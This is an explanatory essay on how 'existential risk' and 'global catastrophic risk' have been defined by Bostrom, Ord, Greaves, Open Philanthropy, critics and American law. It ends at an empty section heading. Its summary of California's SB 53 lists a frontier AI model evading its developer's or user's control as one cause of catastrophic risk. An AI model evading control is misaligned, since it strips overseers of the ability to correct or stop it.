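# Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk as Names for the Far-Future Cause

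## The far-future cause and the organisations that named it

"Existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" both refer to the worst disasters that could befall humanity, but they do not cover quite the same ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined "existential risk", reserved the term for human extinction and for a permanent, drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A pandemic that killed half of the people alive, some four billion, would be a global catastrophe by any usual definition, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt and civilisation recovered. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) excluded even the worst plagues and wars of the past because they had not determined the long-term fate of the species.

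The difference matters to anyone deciding what to fund. Suppose a foundation can buy either a stockpile of masks, which would prevent many deaths in a severe pandemic, or a sealed refuge in which a few thousand people could outlast almost any pandemic. If the foundation exists to reduce global catastrophic risk, it has an obvious reason to buy the masks. If it exists to reduce existential risk, the refuge may be the better purchase, because the masks then count only so far as they make extinction or permanent collapse less likely. The name a movement uses to recruit people and raise money also gives strangers their first idea of what it cares about.

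Researchers and donors have used both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" as names for the far-future cause, which is philanthropy and research aimed at influencing humanity's very long-run future. Most of the people who argued over the names shared the vocabulary of a movement that took shape in Oxford.

### Effective altruism and its vocabulary

That movement is effective altruism. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes it as a research field and a practical community whose members look for the best ways of doing good and act on what they find. Its early work did not concern the far future. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who developed the movement's ideas with his colleague William MacAskill, compared health programmes in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude. A donor who did not choose between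 them could easily lose 99% of the good the same money might have done.

If charities differ that much within one field, whole fields may differ too, so effective altruists also compare cause areas. A cause area is a broad class of problem, such as malaria, factory farming or pandemics, that a donor can choose before choosing a charity. Open Philanthropy, a funder whose name changes recur throughout this subject, scores cause areas on three criteria, which it defines in its *Glossary of Terms*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from others, especially other large donors. Tractability is whether a funder has a clear way to make progress.

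Lead poisoning illustrates the criteria. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, estimates that lead kills around a million people a year, and says that philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on the problem before it set up a dedicated fund in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also had evidence that action worked. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority stepped in, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

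Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), the funder's first survey of the field, described enormous possible harm and little work to prevent it. Its staff found only a few small organisations working on such risks in general, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. They wrote that they had no good sense of which interventions would be most effective, and no strong understanding of how more money would reduce the risk.

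Such a cause stays in contention because of its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, the same as saving 1,000 people for certain. A donor who chooses projects by expected value will back some that will probably fail, which Open Philanthropy calls "hits-based giving". Expected value is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, though, and the 2014 survey found no reliable estimate of the overall size of these risks. The survey's guess, made "with very limited confidence", was that new technology was a bigger danger than asteroids or volcanoes.

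Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy reduces it to three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse. Expected-value calculations based on the second premise produce very large numbers. Bostrom made such a calculation in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, well before the word "longtermism" was common. *Existential risk*, an Alignment Forum encyclopaedia entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, quotes his central figure: lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future would run for one billion, an extra percentage point of probability that it happens at all is worth one per cent of that, or 10 million years.

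Bostrom addressed that result to utilitarians, who judge an act by the total wellbeing it can be expected to produce, and people with other moral views need not accept it. Longtermism is a moral claim about what matters, distinct from the grants, institutes and research projects that make up the far-future cause. A person can spend a career working to prevent engineered pandemics without holding any opinion about the distant future.

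### The organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with money from James Martin, a donor to the university. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, with European Union funding. Risks to humanity were one of three interests that emerged in that period. Artificial intelligence became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014).

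The institute peaked at around 40 staff just before the Covid-19 pandemic. By then Open Philanthropy had become its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He worked there for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased. The faculty may well remember these years differently.

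The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit devoted to one hazard, artificial intelligence that people cannot control. Although it was tiny by the standards of later AI research, it and the Oxford institute were the two largest organisations in the 2014 survey, each with an annual budget of about $1.1 million.

Two more institutes took their names from the two labels. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began at Cambridge in 2012, with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees among its founders. It had close ties to the Oxford institute from the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became its first executive director, and in late 2013 the two universities still shared the centre's only employee. Seth Baum and colleagues founded the other institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

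The funder has the most complicated history. It began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell, which recommends charities on the evidence that they work, mostly in global health. Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, calls Alexander Berger, his colleague since 2011, a co-founder from that period. The money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the name Open Philanthropy dates from 2014 and originally referred both to openness to many causes and to the unusual practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna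 and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

Most of that history lies outside the far-future cause. For years Open Philanthropy ran two portfolios. One, Global Health and Wellbeing, covered malaria, economic growth and farm animal welfare. The other, whose name kept changing, covered pandemics, advanced AI, forecasting and the recruitment of people to work on such risks.

### The labels in order of date

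- **2002.** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks* and gives the category its name. Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale at the time, three years before the Oxford institute existed.
- **2008.** The phrase "global catastrophic risk" gets its standard book. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, bring together 25 experts on hazards that could bring death and destruction on a global scale, from natural disasters and nuclear war to totalitarianism and general artificial intelligence. Oxford University Press publishes the volume in July, and the institute holds a conference on the subject the same year.
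- **2012.** The Cambridge centre opens with "existential risk" in its title.
- **2014.** In February the funder's survey of the field appears under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks". The funder adopts the name Open Philanthropy in the same year.
- **2015 to 2018.** Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risks" for this side of its giving. Its staff confirmed in *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, that this was the original name, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018.
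- **Around 2020.** "Longtermism" spreads. Ord introduces it to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020), a book whose subtitle contains "existential risk". In the years between 2018 and 2023 Open Philanthropy also renames its portfolio "Longtermism".
- **2023.** The portfolio becomes "Global Catastrophic Risks" again. By the autumn Open Philanthropy is advertising jobs on a "Global Catastrophic Risks team, formerly known as the Longtermism team". The group that recruits and supports people for the field, until then "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", becomes Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.
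- **October 2025.** Open Philanthropy changes the title of its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", and explains the change in its *AI Program Update* (2025).
- **November 2025.** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and turns its programmes into funds that other donors can join. The older label survives in one of them: a staff member's post for effective altruists, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, lists a Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which pays for work that cuts across the different risks.

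The Oxford philosophers used both terms, so these dates don't show a contest between their phrase and a Californian funder's. The first two entries both involve Bostrom, who coined "existential risk" and six years later co-edited the book that made "global catastrophic risk" familiar. His institute used both terms throughout its life, and its closing web page lists the relevant papers under one heading, "Existential and Catastrophic Risk".

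People in the field did not sort themselves by label either. For the 2014 survey, the funder's staff spoke to Baum and to Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Oxford institute. Shulman's list of organisations that identified themselves with existential risk included Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he said gave existential risk strong weight but did not limit itself to it. Baum's list of organisations working across global catastrophic risks included the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both men listed the Future of Humanity Institute first.

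## What counts as an existential risk

The 2002 paper that introduced "existential risk" begins by classifying risks of every size. Bostrom describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid, in which scope is personal, local or global and intensity is endurable or terminal. Victims of an endurable harm can recover or find ways to cope. A terminal harm kills them, or irreversibly cripples them so badly that they lose most of their chance of the life they wanted. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash or a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal. A national recession is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable.

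Existential risks are both global and terminal. The bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Either is enough, so a risk is also existential if the species would survive but permanently lose most of what it could have done.

Probability is not part of the grid, and Bostrom judges it by the evidence people have at the time. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time. He also says that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humanity. If a small chance of disaster is enough for the atomic test to count, the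 exchange can be excluded only if humanity would almost certainly recover from it.

Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. In 2002 he defined the classes in terms of "posthumanity", a condition in which people or their successors have abilities far beyond those of present humans. In 2013 he redefined them in terms of "technological maturity", a level of technology that permits the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

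| Class in 2002 | What happens | Example | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction | A terrorist releases an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never reach posthumanity | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors cannot rebuild because the easily mined coal and oil have gone | Humanity collapses for good, collapses repeatedly, or levels off |
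| Shriek | Humanity reaches posthumanity, but only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable | A few people control the first machine of superhuman intelligence and shape the world to their own tastes | Humanity reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably flawed form |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses the things we value | Space settlers who spend everything on sending out more settlers crowd out all the others | Ruin comes after technological maturity but before humanity has realised its potential |

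The definition changed along with the classes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". The words "premature" and "desirable" are new to the definition, though "desirable" had appeared in 2002 in the account of shrieks. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that a definition needs "premature" because the universe will eventually run down and humanity will go extinct whatever anyone does, so only an early end is a catastrophe worth trying to prevent.

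Toby Ord gave a much shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. He does not mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential anyway. He also omits the word "permanent", though Greaves notes that he intends it. "Humanity" is shorthand for something close to Bostrom's longer phrase, and *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post for effective altruists, quotes Ord's remark that he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. The largest change is that Ord sets no standard like technological maturity. He treats potential as the set of all futures open to humanity and leaves later generations to decide which are best.

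### Four test cases

If a pandemic killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people, about 80 million would be left. If the survivors rebuilt civilisation, the pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe under any of the three wordings, because intelligent life would have survived and the loss would not be permanent. But we could only know this in hindsight. Bostrom was not sure that a collapsed civilisation would rise again, since its predecessors might have used up the resources that a primitive society needs, although surviving records of our technology would help. A pathogen that could kill 99 per cent of people therefore poses an existential risk beforehand, even if the pandemic turns out not to be an existential catastrophe.

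A permanent world government that killed nobody but kept almost everyone in misery for as long as humanity lasted would qualify under all three wordings, because of the clause about potential. Permanence matters here too. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable risk, though he called it "extremely horrible". If the permanent regime also froze technology, it would be a crunch, and if it ruled a posthuman world, it would be a shriek. Because the number of deaths plays no part in the classification, this regime can qualify even though a plague that kills 7.9 billion people does not.

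Definitions differ on whether a permanent halt to technology at today's level, with life otherwise going on much as it does now, counts as an existential risk. Bostrom counts it, listing "technological arrest" among his crunches in 2002 and levelling off before technological maturity in 2013. It qualifies under his clause about potential only because he has already said what that potential is. Ord describes extinction, a collapse without recovery and a permanent dystopia as ways of losing potential. A comfortable plateau is not obviously any of these, so whether it fits his definition is unclear until someone specifies what humanity's potential consists of.

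Whether a plateau counts as an existential risk matters because people might choose one. Bostrom says a crunch could be caused by, among other things, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and stops progress. A commentary from CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University, concludes that on this definition any social or political tendency that held back the advance of intelligence could itself count as an existential risk.

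In the last case, people freely choose to have fewer children in each generation until no one is left. The extinction clause covers this, and none of the definitions makes an exception for voluntary extinction. Bostrom considered this possibility in 2002 when discussing the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop reproducing. He thought the movement very unlikely to succeed, and added that if it really were better not to exist, dying out would not be a disaster, so only a mistaken decision to die out counts. A population that shrank and then held steady at a few million would not fall under the extinction clause. Whether its loss of potential was "drastic" would depend on how much it matters that more people live.

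### Judging permanence

If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the future's value, nobody can confirm one when it happens. Extinction leaves no one to check, and the survivors of any other catastrophe, such as a totalitarian takeover, can always hope that their descendants will recover.

Defining the term by results also counts some odd events as catastrophes. Small acts affect which people are later born, so helping a stranger across a road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Under this definition, helping the stranger would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not fatal to the definition, since nobody could have predicted the result and it has no implications for how to treat strangers.

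She prefers to define the term by expected value. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of what people could reasonably expect from the future:

(expected value before the event − expected value given the event) > α × (expected value before the event − expected value given immediate, painless extinction)

The fraction α might be 90 per cent, though Greaves says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. One of her examples is a dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of losing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 5 and extinction 0, and that everyone expected the free future before the takeover. The takeover reduces the expected value to 1 per cent of 100 plus 99 per cent of 5, or 5.95. This is a loss of about 94 per cent, so the takeover qualifies on either threshold. If the chance of escape were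 30 per cent, the loss would be 66.5 per cent, and the takeover would qualify at 50 per cent but not at 90.

People can therefore judge whether a catastrophe is existential without waiting for the end of history. But they still need to estimate the probability of recovery, and in *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) doubt that anyone can do this well. They call whether a single global catastrophe could alter humanity's whole trajectory "one of the great unanswered questions of history", and economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead.

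The phrase "given the event" also needs care. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and a public that was still hopeful finds out. Their expectations for the future collapse. If "given the event" means updating on the news, the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, although the takeover did the damage. Greaves therefore asks what the event would cause, holding fixed whatever had already happened. Finding out doesn't make the regime more durable, so on her version only the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

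Permanence may still have to go back into the definition for another reason. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the expected loss equals that of extinction, but humanity's prospects from 2200 onwards are unaffected. Requiring permanence would exclude this case. She regards this exclusion as a way to focus attention on realistic dangers, almost all of which involve lasting losses.

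### Deciding what the potential is

"Potential" is hard to define, and Greaves thinks the workable reading makes it equivalent to expected value. She rejects two others. If it means the best future that remains possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling has not reduced humanity's potential at all, because the best future is still possible. If it means the future humanity could expect by acting as well as possible from now on, this reading ignores the reason catastrophes such as permanent tyranny worry people, which is that humanity will not act as well as possible.

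Expected value depends on a theory of what is valuable. On the total view in population ethics, a world is better the greater the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Early extinction is then an enormous loss, because it prevents so many good lives. It is less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" views, which, roughly, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. Some philosophers give preventing suffering far more weight than creating happiness, and others think that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement. People who agree on all the facts about a disaster could therefore disagree about whether it was existential.

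Bostrom saw the problem in 2002 and gave an example that conflicts with his own picture of the future. Most people alive today want very much not to die. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then reaching posthumanity smoothly in eighty years would be a major existential risk unless a way to prolong or preserve life came first, because nearly everyone now living would have died by then. He called this a "profound axiological problem" and left it unsolved.

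### The objection that the definition favours one future

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the definition in 2021, when Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the two institutes that had done most to establish the subject. They argue that the definition belongs to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable for people to become, or give way to, enhanced posthuman beings. Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations, we may be obliged to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future.

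Few people hold even one of these beliefs. In a survey Cremer and Kemp cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians are only part of that family. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may still be true, but they think a field with influence over governments should not rely on one contested view. Their best example is that Bostrom's definition counts as existential risks both extinction in a nuclear war in the near future and a world in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress.

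Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's wording. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risk and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people must know what the potential is before they can tell what threatens it. They add that the closing chapter of *The Precipice* discusses space settlement at length, and that Ord never explains why a permanent return to life without agriculture would destroy humanity's potential. They find Bostrom's explicit transhumanism easier to argue with, because a reader can see it and reject it.

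One proposal would split the subject into four parts. Two would be philosophical, covering the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society. The other two would study the causes of global catastrophes and of human extinction, and could proceed without settling the ethical questions. The proposal responds to a practical confusion. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 6, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

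Cremer and Kemp concede part of the case for the existing definition. Almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good futures, so people can agree on some threats without agreeing on a goal. They think most such agreement is about extinction. Greaves gives a reason to doubt this. People who think early extinction would not be very bad, because they care most about suffering or about animals, may still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe. Restricting the subject to extinction would leave out the danger those people take most seriously, as well as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

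Greaves also considers a purely descriptive definition, with no value terms, which scientists might find easier to use, but she is not persuaded that it is worth constructing. She would keep the broad concept evaluative and use it to guide separate, more factual studies of particular events, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. In practice, this is close to the division of labour Cremer and Kemp want, but they and Greaves still disagree about whether one term should cover all outcomes as bad as extinction. Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody has said how large a loss must be to count. Greaves accepts that the threshold α is partly arbitrary, and thinks it should be, because the idea it captures is vague in the same way.

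The objection is strongest against the 2013 classes, which are defined in terms of technological maturity. Someone can accept that an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's potential for "desirable" development but deny that technological maturity is relevant to it. The billion-year sustainable society would then count as a success.

### Historical atrocities

The humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, that the definition sets the threshold so high that no recorded event could reach it, including genocide, slavery, the world wars and the Black Death. They quote Bostrom's remark that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". They also point to a graph in the 2013 paper on which the Holocaust and two world wars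 barely interrupt the rise in world population. They consider this attitude colonialist, and cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already been through the ecosystem collapse and forced relocation that others now fear from climate change.

*The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, makes a more recent version of the complaint. It argues that theories of existential risk treat hazards that would not end humanity as less urgent, and that their adherents put climate change in that group while its harms fall mostly on racialised and Indigenous peoples.

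Bostrom's 2002 paper partly answers this. He wrote that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or "not very serious", and he noted that a Nazi-style regime could be terminal for the people it persecuted. Genocide has the highest intensity on his grid and differs from an existential risk only in scope. But he goes further than the grid requires in the sentence about ripples, saying that past catastrophes have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That is a claim about how much they mattered, and it needs evidence.

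Schuster and Woods also argue, on Bostrom's own terms, that genocide permanently constrains humanity's potential, because its perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good. The loss is certainly permanent. Whether it is drastic for humanity as a whole depends on how much of the future's value lies in the variety of its peoples, and a theory that counts only total wellbeing will give that variety little weight of its own. Bostrom's definition does not settle the matter, because it does not specify what counts as "potential".

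Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't settle how much effort smaller catastrophes deserve. In 2013 he warned against spending limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", a phrase that Cremer and Kemp think plausibly refers to work on lesser global disasters. To give such work low priority, Bostrom needed a further argument, that preventing extinction and permanent collapse deserves nearly all the effort. People can use his definition without accepting that argument.

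## What counts as a global catastrophic risk, and how the two categories overlap

Bostrom defined existential risk precisely enough for critics to argue over single words, but he and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković deliberately defined "global catastrophic risk" loosely. In the introduction to their 2008 volume, they apply the term to any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small. One that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, is large enough, even if some region of the world escapes it. They saw no need at that stage to set a threshold between those figures.

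The upper figures are a thousand times the lower ones, which leaves a wide range undecided. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed about 230,000 people, and the introduction doesn't settle whether it was a global catastrophe. Seth Baum, in his review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, described global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. His wording makes the upper figures a minimum, whereas in the introduction they are only a size that certainly qualifies. A disaster that killed three million people would not qualify under Baum's wording but might under the editors'.

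Global catastrophes have happened many times, even if the minimum is 10 million deaths. Bostrom and Ćirković's "very partial" list includes the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, smallpox among Native Americans, the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the Spanish flu and both world wars. Several of these took place almost entirely inside one country, so an event seems to qualify by its death toll, with little regard to how far it spread. The editors' diagram of risks uses genocide as an example of a local harm, yet their list of global catastrophes includes the Nazi genocides.

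Ten million deaths is also a shrinking share of humanity, down from more than 2 per cent when the Black Death reached Europe to about 0.12 per cent now. Applying the threshold requires deciding what counts as one event. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year and so passes 10 million in about 17 years, but few people would call it a single catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković admit that their list could grow depending on how "various misfortunes and chronic conditions" are separated and classified.

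### The book's thirteen hazards

By Baum's count, 13 of the volume's 22 chapters cover one hazard each. The editors sort the hazards by origin. The risks from nature are supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. The risks from unintended consequences are climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments and social collapse. The risks from hostile acts are nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

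Bostrom and Ćirković call the sorting "often fairly arbitrary". An earthquake is a natural event, but the number of deaths depends on where and how people build, since an earthquake does little damage to people who live in tents. A nuclear explosion is a human act, but wind and rain affect how many people the fallout kills. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a paper from a 2016 Cambridge conference, proposes sorting scenarios by which critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and how prevention fails. That should group together hazards that the book separates. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and fine particles, which is one of the editors' reasons for studying them in one volume.

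Some of the thirteen are not global catastrophic risks, judging by their own chapters. Baum notes that the chapter on physics experiments finds no credible danger, and that according to the climate chapter a global catastrophe is unlikely any time soon but cannot be ruled out. The editors included small risks deliberately, because it is useful to learn that a risk is small. They also count what they call subjective risks, as Bostrom had done with the first atomic test, so a collider experiment that almost certainly cannot harm anyone still carries a risk for people who aren't sure. Inclusion in the book therefore does not indicate how probable a risk is, and the editors warn readers not to treat a chapter's length as a measure of danger.

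Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, thought biodiversity was the most glaring omission. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) has a chapter on ecological collapse but none on nanotechnology, totalitarianism or physics experiments. Two groups can therefore use the same label for quite different lists of risks.

The book was new partly because it was an edited volume. Baum named five earlier works on the subject, by John Leslie, Martin Rees, Richard Posner, Jason Matheny and Cass Sunstein, and pointed out that each had a single author. He mentioned no other edited volume. None of the five titles contains the words "global catastrophic risk". Until then, separate research communities had mostly studied each hazard alone, and Baum saw the book as a sign that a field was forming.

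### Harm or a change of trajectory

Open Philanthropy first used a different test. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a 2014 post on how the funder would choose among these hazards, Alexander Berger defined global catastrophic risks as those that could be bad enough to worsen "the very long-term trajectory of humanity", without specifying a number of deaths. His examples range from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilisation or human extinction.

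Antibiotic resistance may meet one test but not the other. Berger's colleagues had investigated it as a possible global catastrophic risk, and he concluded that it was unlikely to threaten civilisation. People lived without antibiotics until about 1940, and most of the gains against infectious disease came before then. Later in 2014, a review commissioned by the British government projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050 if resistance kept growing. Other researchers have disputed that projection, but if it came true, antibiotic resistance would reach the 2008 volume's figure every year and might still not qualify under Berger's definition.

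A slowdown in growth creates the opposite problem. If income per person grew by 1 per cent a year instead of 2, people would still be about 2.7 times as rich after a century, but not more than seven times as rich. Nobody need die or be worse off than today. Berger's definition covers the slowdown if it is dramatic enough. Under the 2008 volume's figures, it counts only if "economic loss" includes growth that never happened. If it does, the loss would reach $10 trillion in about four years for the world economy, which produces roughly $100 trillion a year.

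Some disagreements about a hazard come from the evidence rather than the definition. Berger found a consultant who thought that the worst geomagnetic storm in 200 years could black out the world for years. Other modelling of a storm of that size suggested a risk that about 10 per cent of Americans would lose power for between two weeks and two years. The global blackout would probably qualify under both tests and the American one perhaps under neither. Better storm research would therefore help more here than a better definition.

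The harm test is more practical, because a statistician can apply it within a few years of a disaster. Nobody can confirm that quickly whether humanity's very long-term trajectory has changed, or whether a loss is permanent, as the definition of existential risk requires. For a funder that cares about distant generations, however, the trajectory test is the right one, and a death toll is only indirect evidence of a change in trajectory.

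Open Philanthropy later moved towards a definition based on harm. By 2015, a post on the GiveWell blog described its work as covering both extinction and disasters that could kill a significant fraction of the world's population or cause disruption far outside the usual range. In its later glossary, Open Philanthropy explains that its staff often ask how far a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophic event that "endangers billions of people", a question a person can answer without any view about the far future.

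### A tenth of humanity, and two laws

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set a much higher figure in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, written for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group, and the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. ScienceAlert, a science news site, quotes their definition as events or processes that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". A tenth of the world was then about 740 million people, 74 times the figure in the 2008 volume. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, also considered events that would kill 10 per cent of humanity or do severe damage on a similar scale, and observed that the present generation had never lived through one.

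Congress put both labels into American law in 2022, the year it first considered them. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) in June. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) summarises the bill as covering events consequential enough to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". Congress enacted a version in December as part of a larger law, and the definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. The enacted wording omits "destroy", which probably makes no practical difference because an event that destroyed civilisation would certainly harm it.

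The same page of the code defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A permanent world dictatorship is thus not an existential risk in American law, although it is one for Bostrom. Congress also defined a joint term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers significant harm to human civilisation and the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure. It took the definition of "critical infrastructure" from an earlier statute, which covers systems vital to the United States. Read literally, the joint term could include the collapse of the American power grid alone. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with other agencies and report to Congress within a year of the law's enactment and every ten years after that.

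California uses "catastrophic risk", without "global", in a law about AI companies. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online database of AI laws, has two parts. The first is the size of the harm, which must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The second is the cause. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, must have contributed materially in one of these ways:

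- It gave expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

One California Assembly analysis of the bill gave the threshold as more than 100 victims, before the legislature settled on 50.

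The 2008 volume's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's 50. California's low figure suits the law's purpose, which is to define the dangers that large developers must assess and publish information about, not to help anyone choose between causes. Still, the shared vocabulary can mislead. The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. If an AI model did the same on its own today, the damage would be ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe, but Bostrom and Ćirković gave $10 billion as an example of too little damage to count as a global catastrophe. Berger did not regard AI accidents or AI-enabled crime as global catastrophic risks.

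| Source | Term | What makes a risk qualify | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Global catastrophic risk | Serious damage to human well-being on a global scale | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little; 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough |
| Berger, for Open Philanthropy, 2014 | Global catastrophic risk | A worse very long-term trajectory for humanity | None |
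| Open Philanthropy, later glossary | Global catastrophic risk | A catastrophic event that endangers billions of people | "Billions" in danger, with no death toll |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2016 | Global catastrophic risk | Mass death or a comparable impact | About a tenth of the world's population |
| U.S. Code, 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or a setback to human civilisation at the global scale | None |
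| AGORA copy of California's law, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | A frontier model contributes materially to one incident of a listed kind | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |

### Three disasters under each definition

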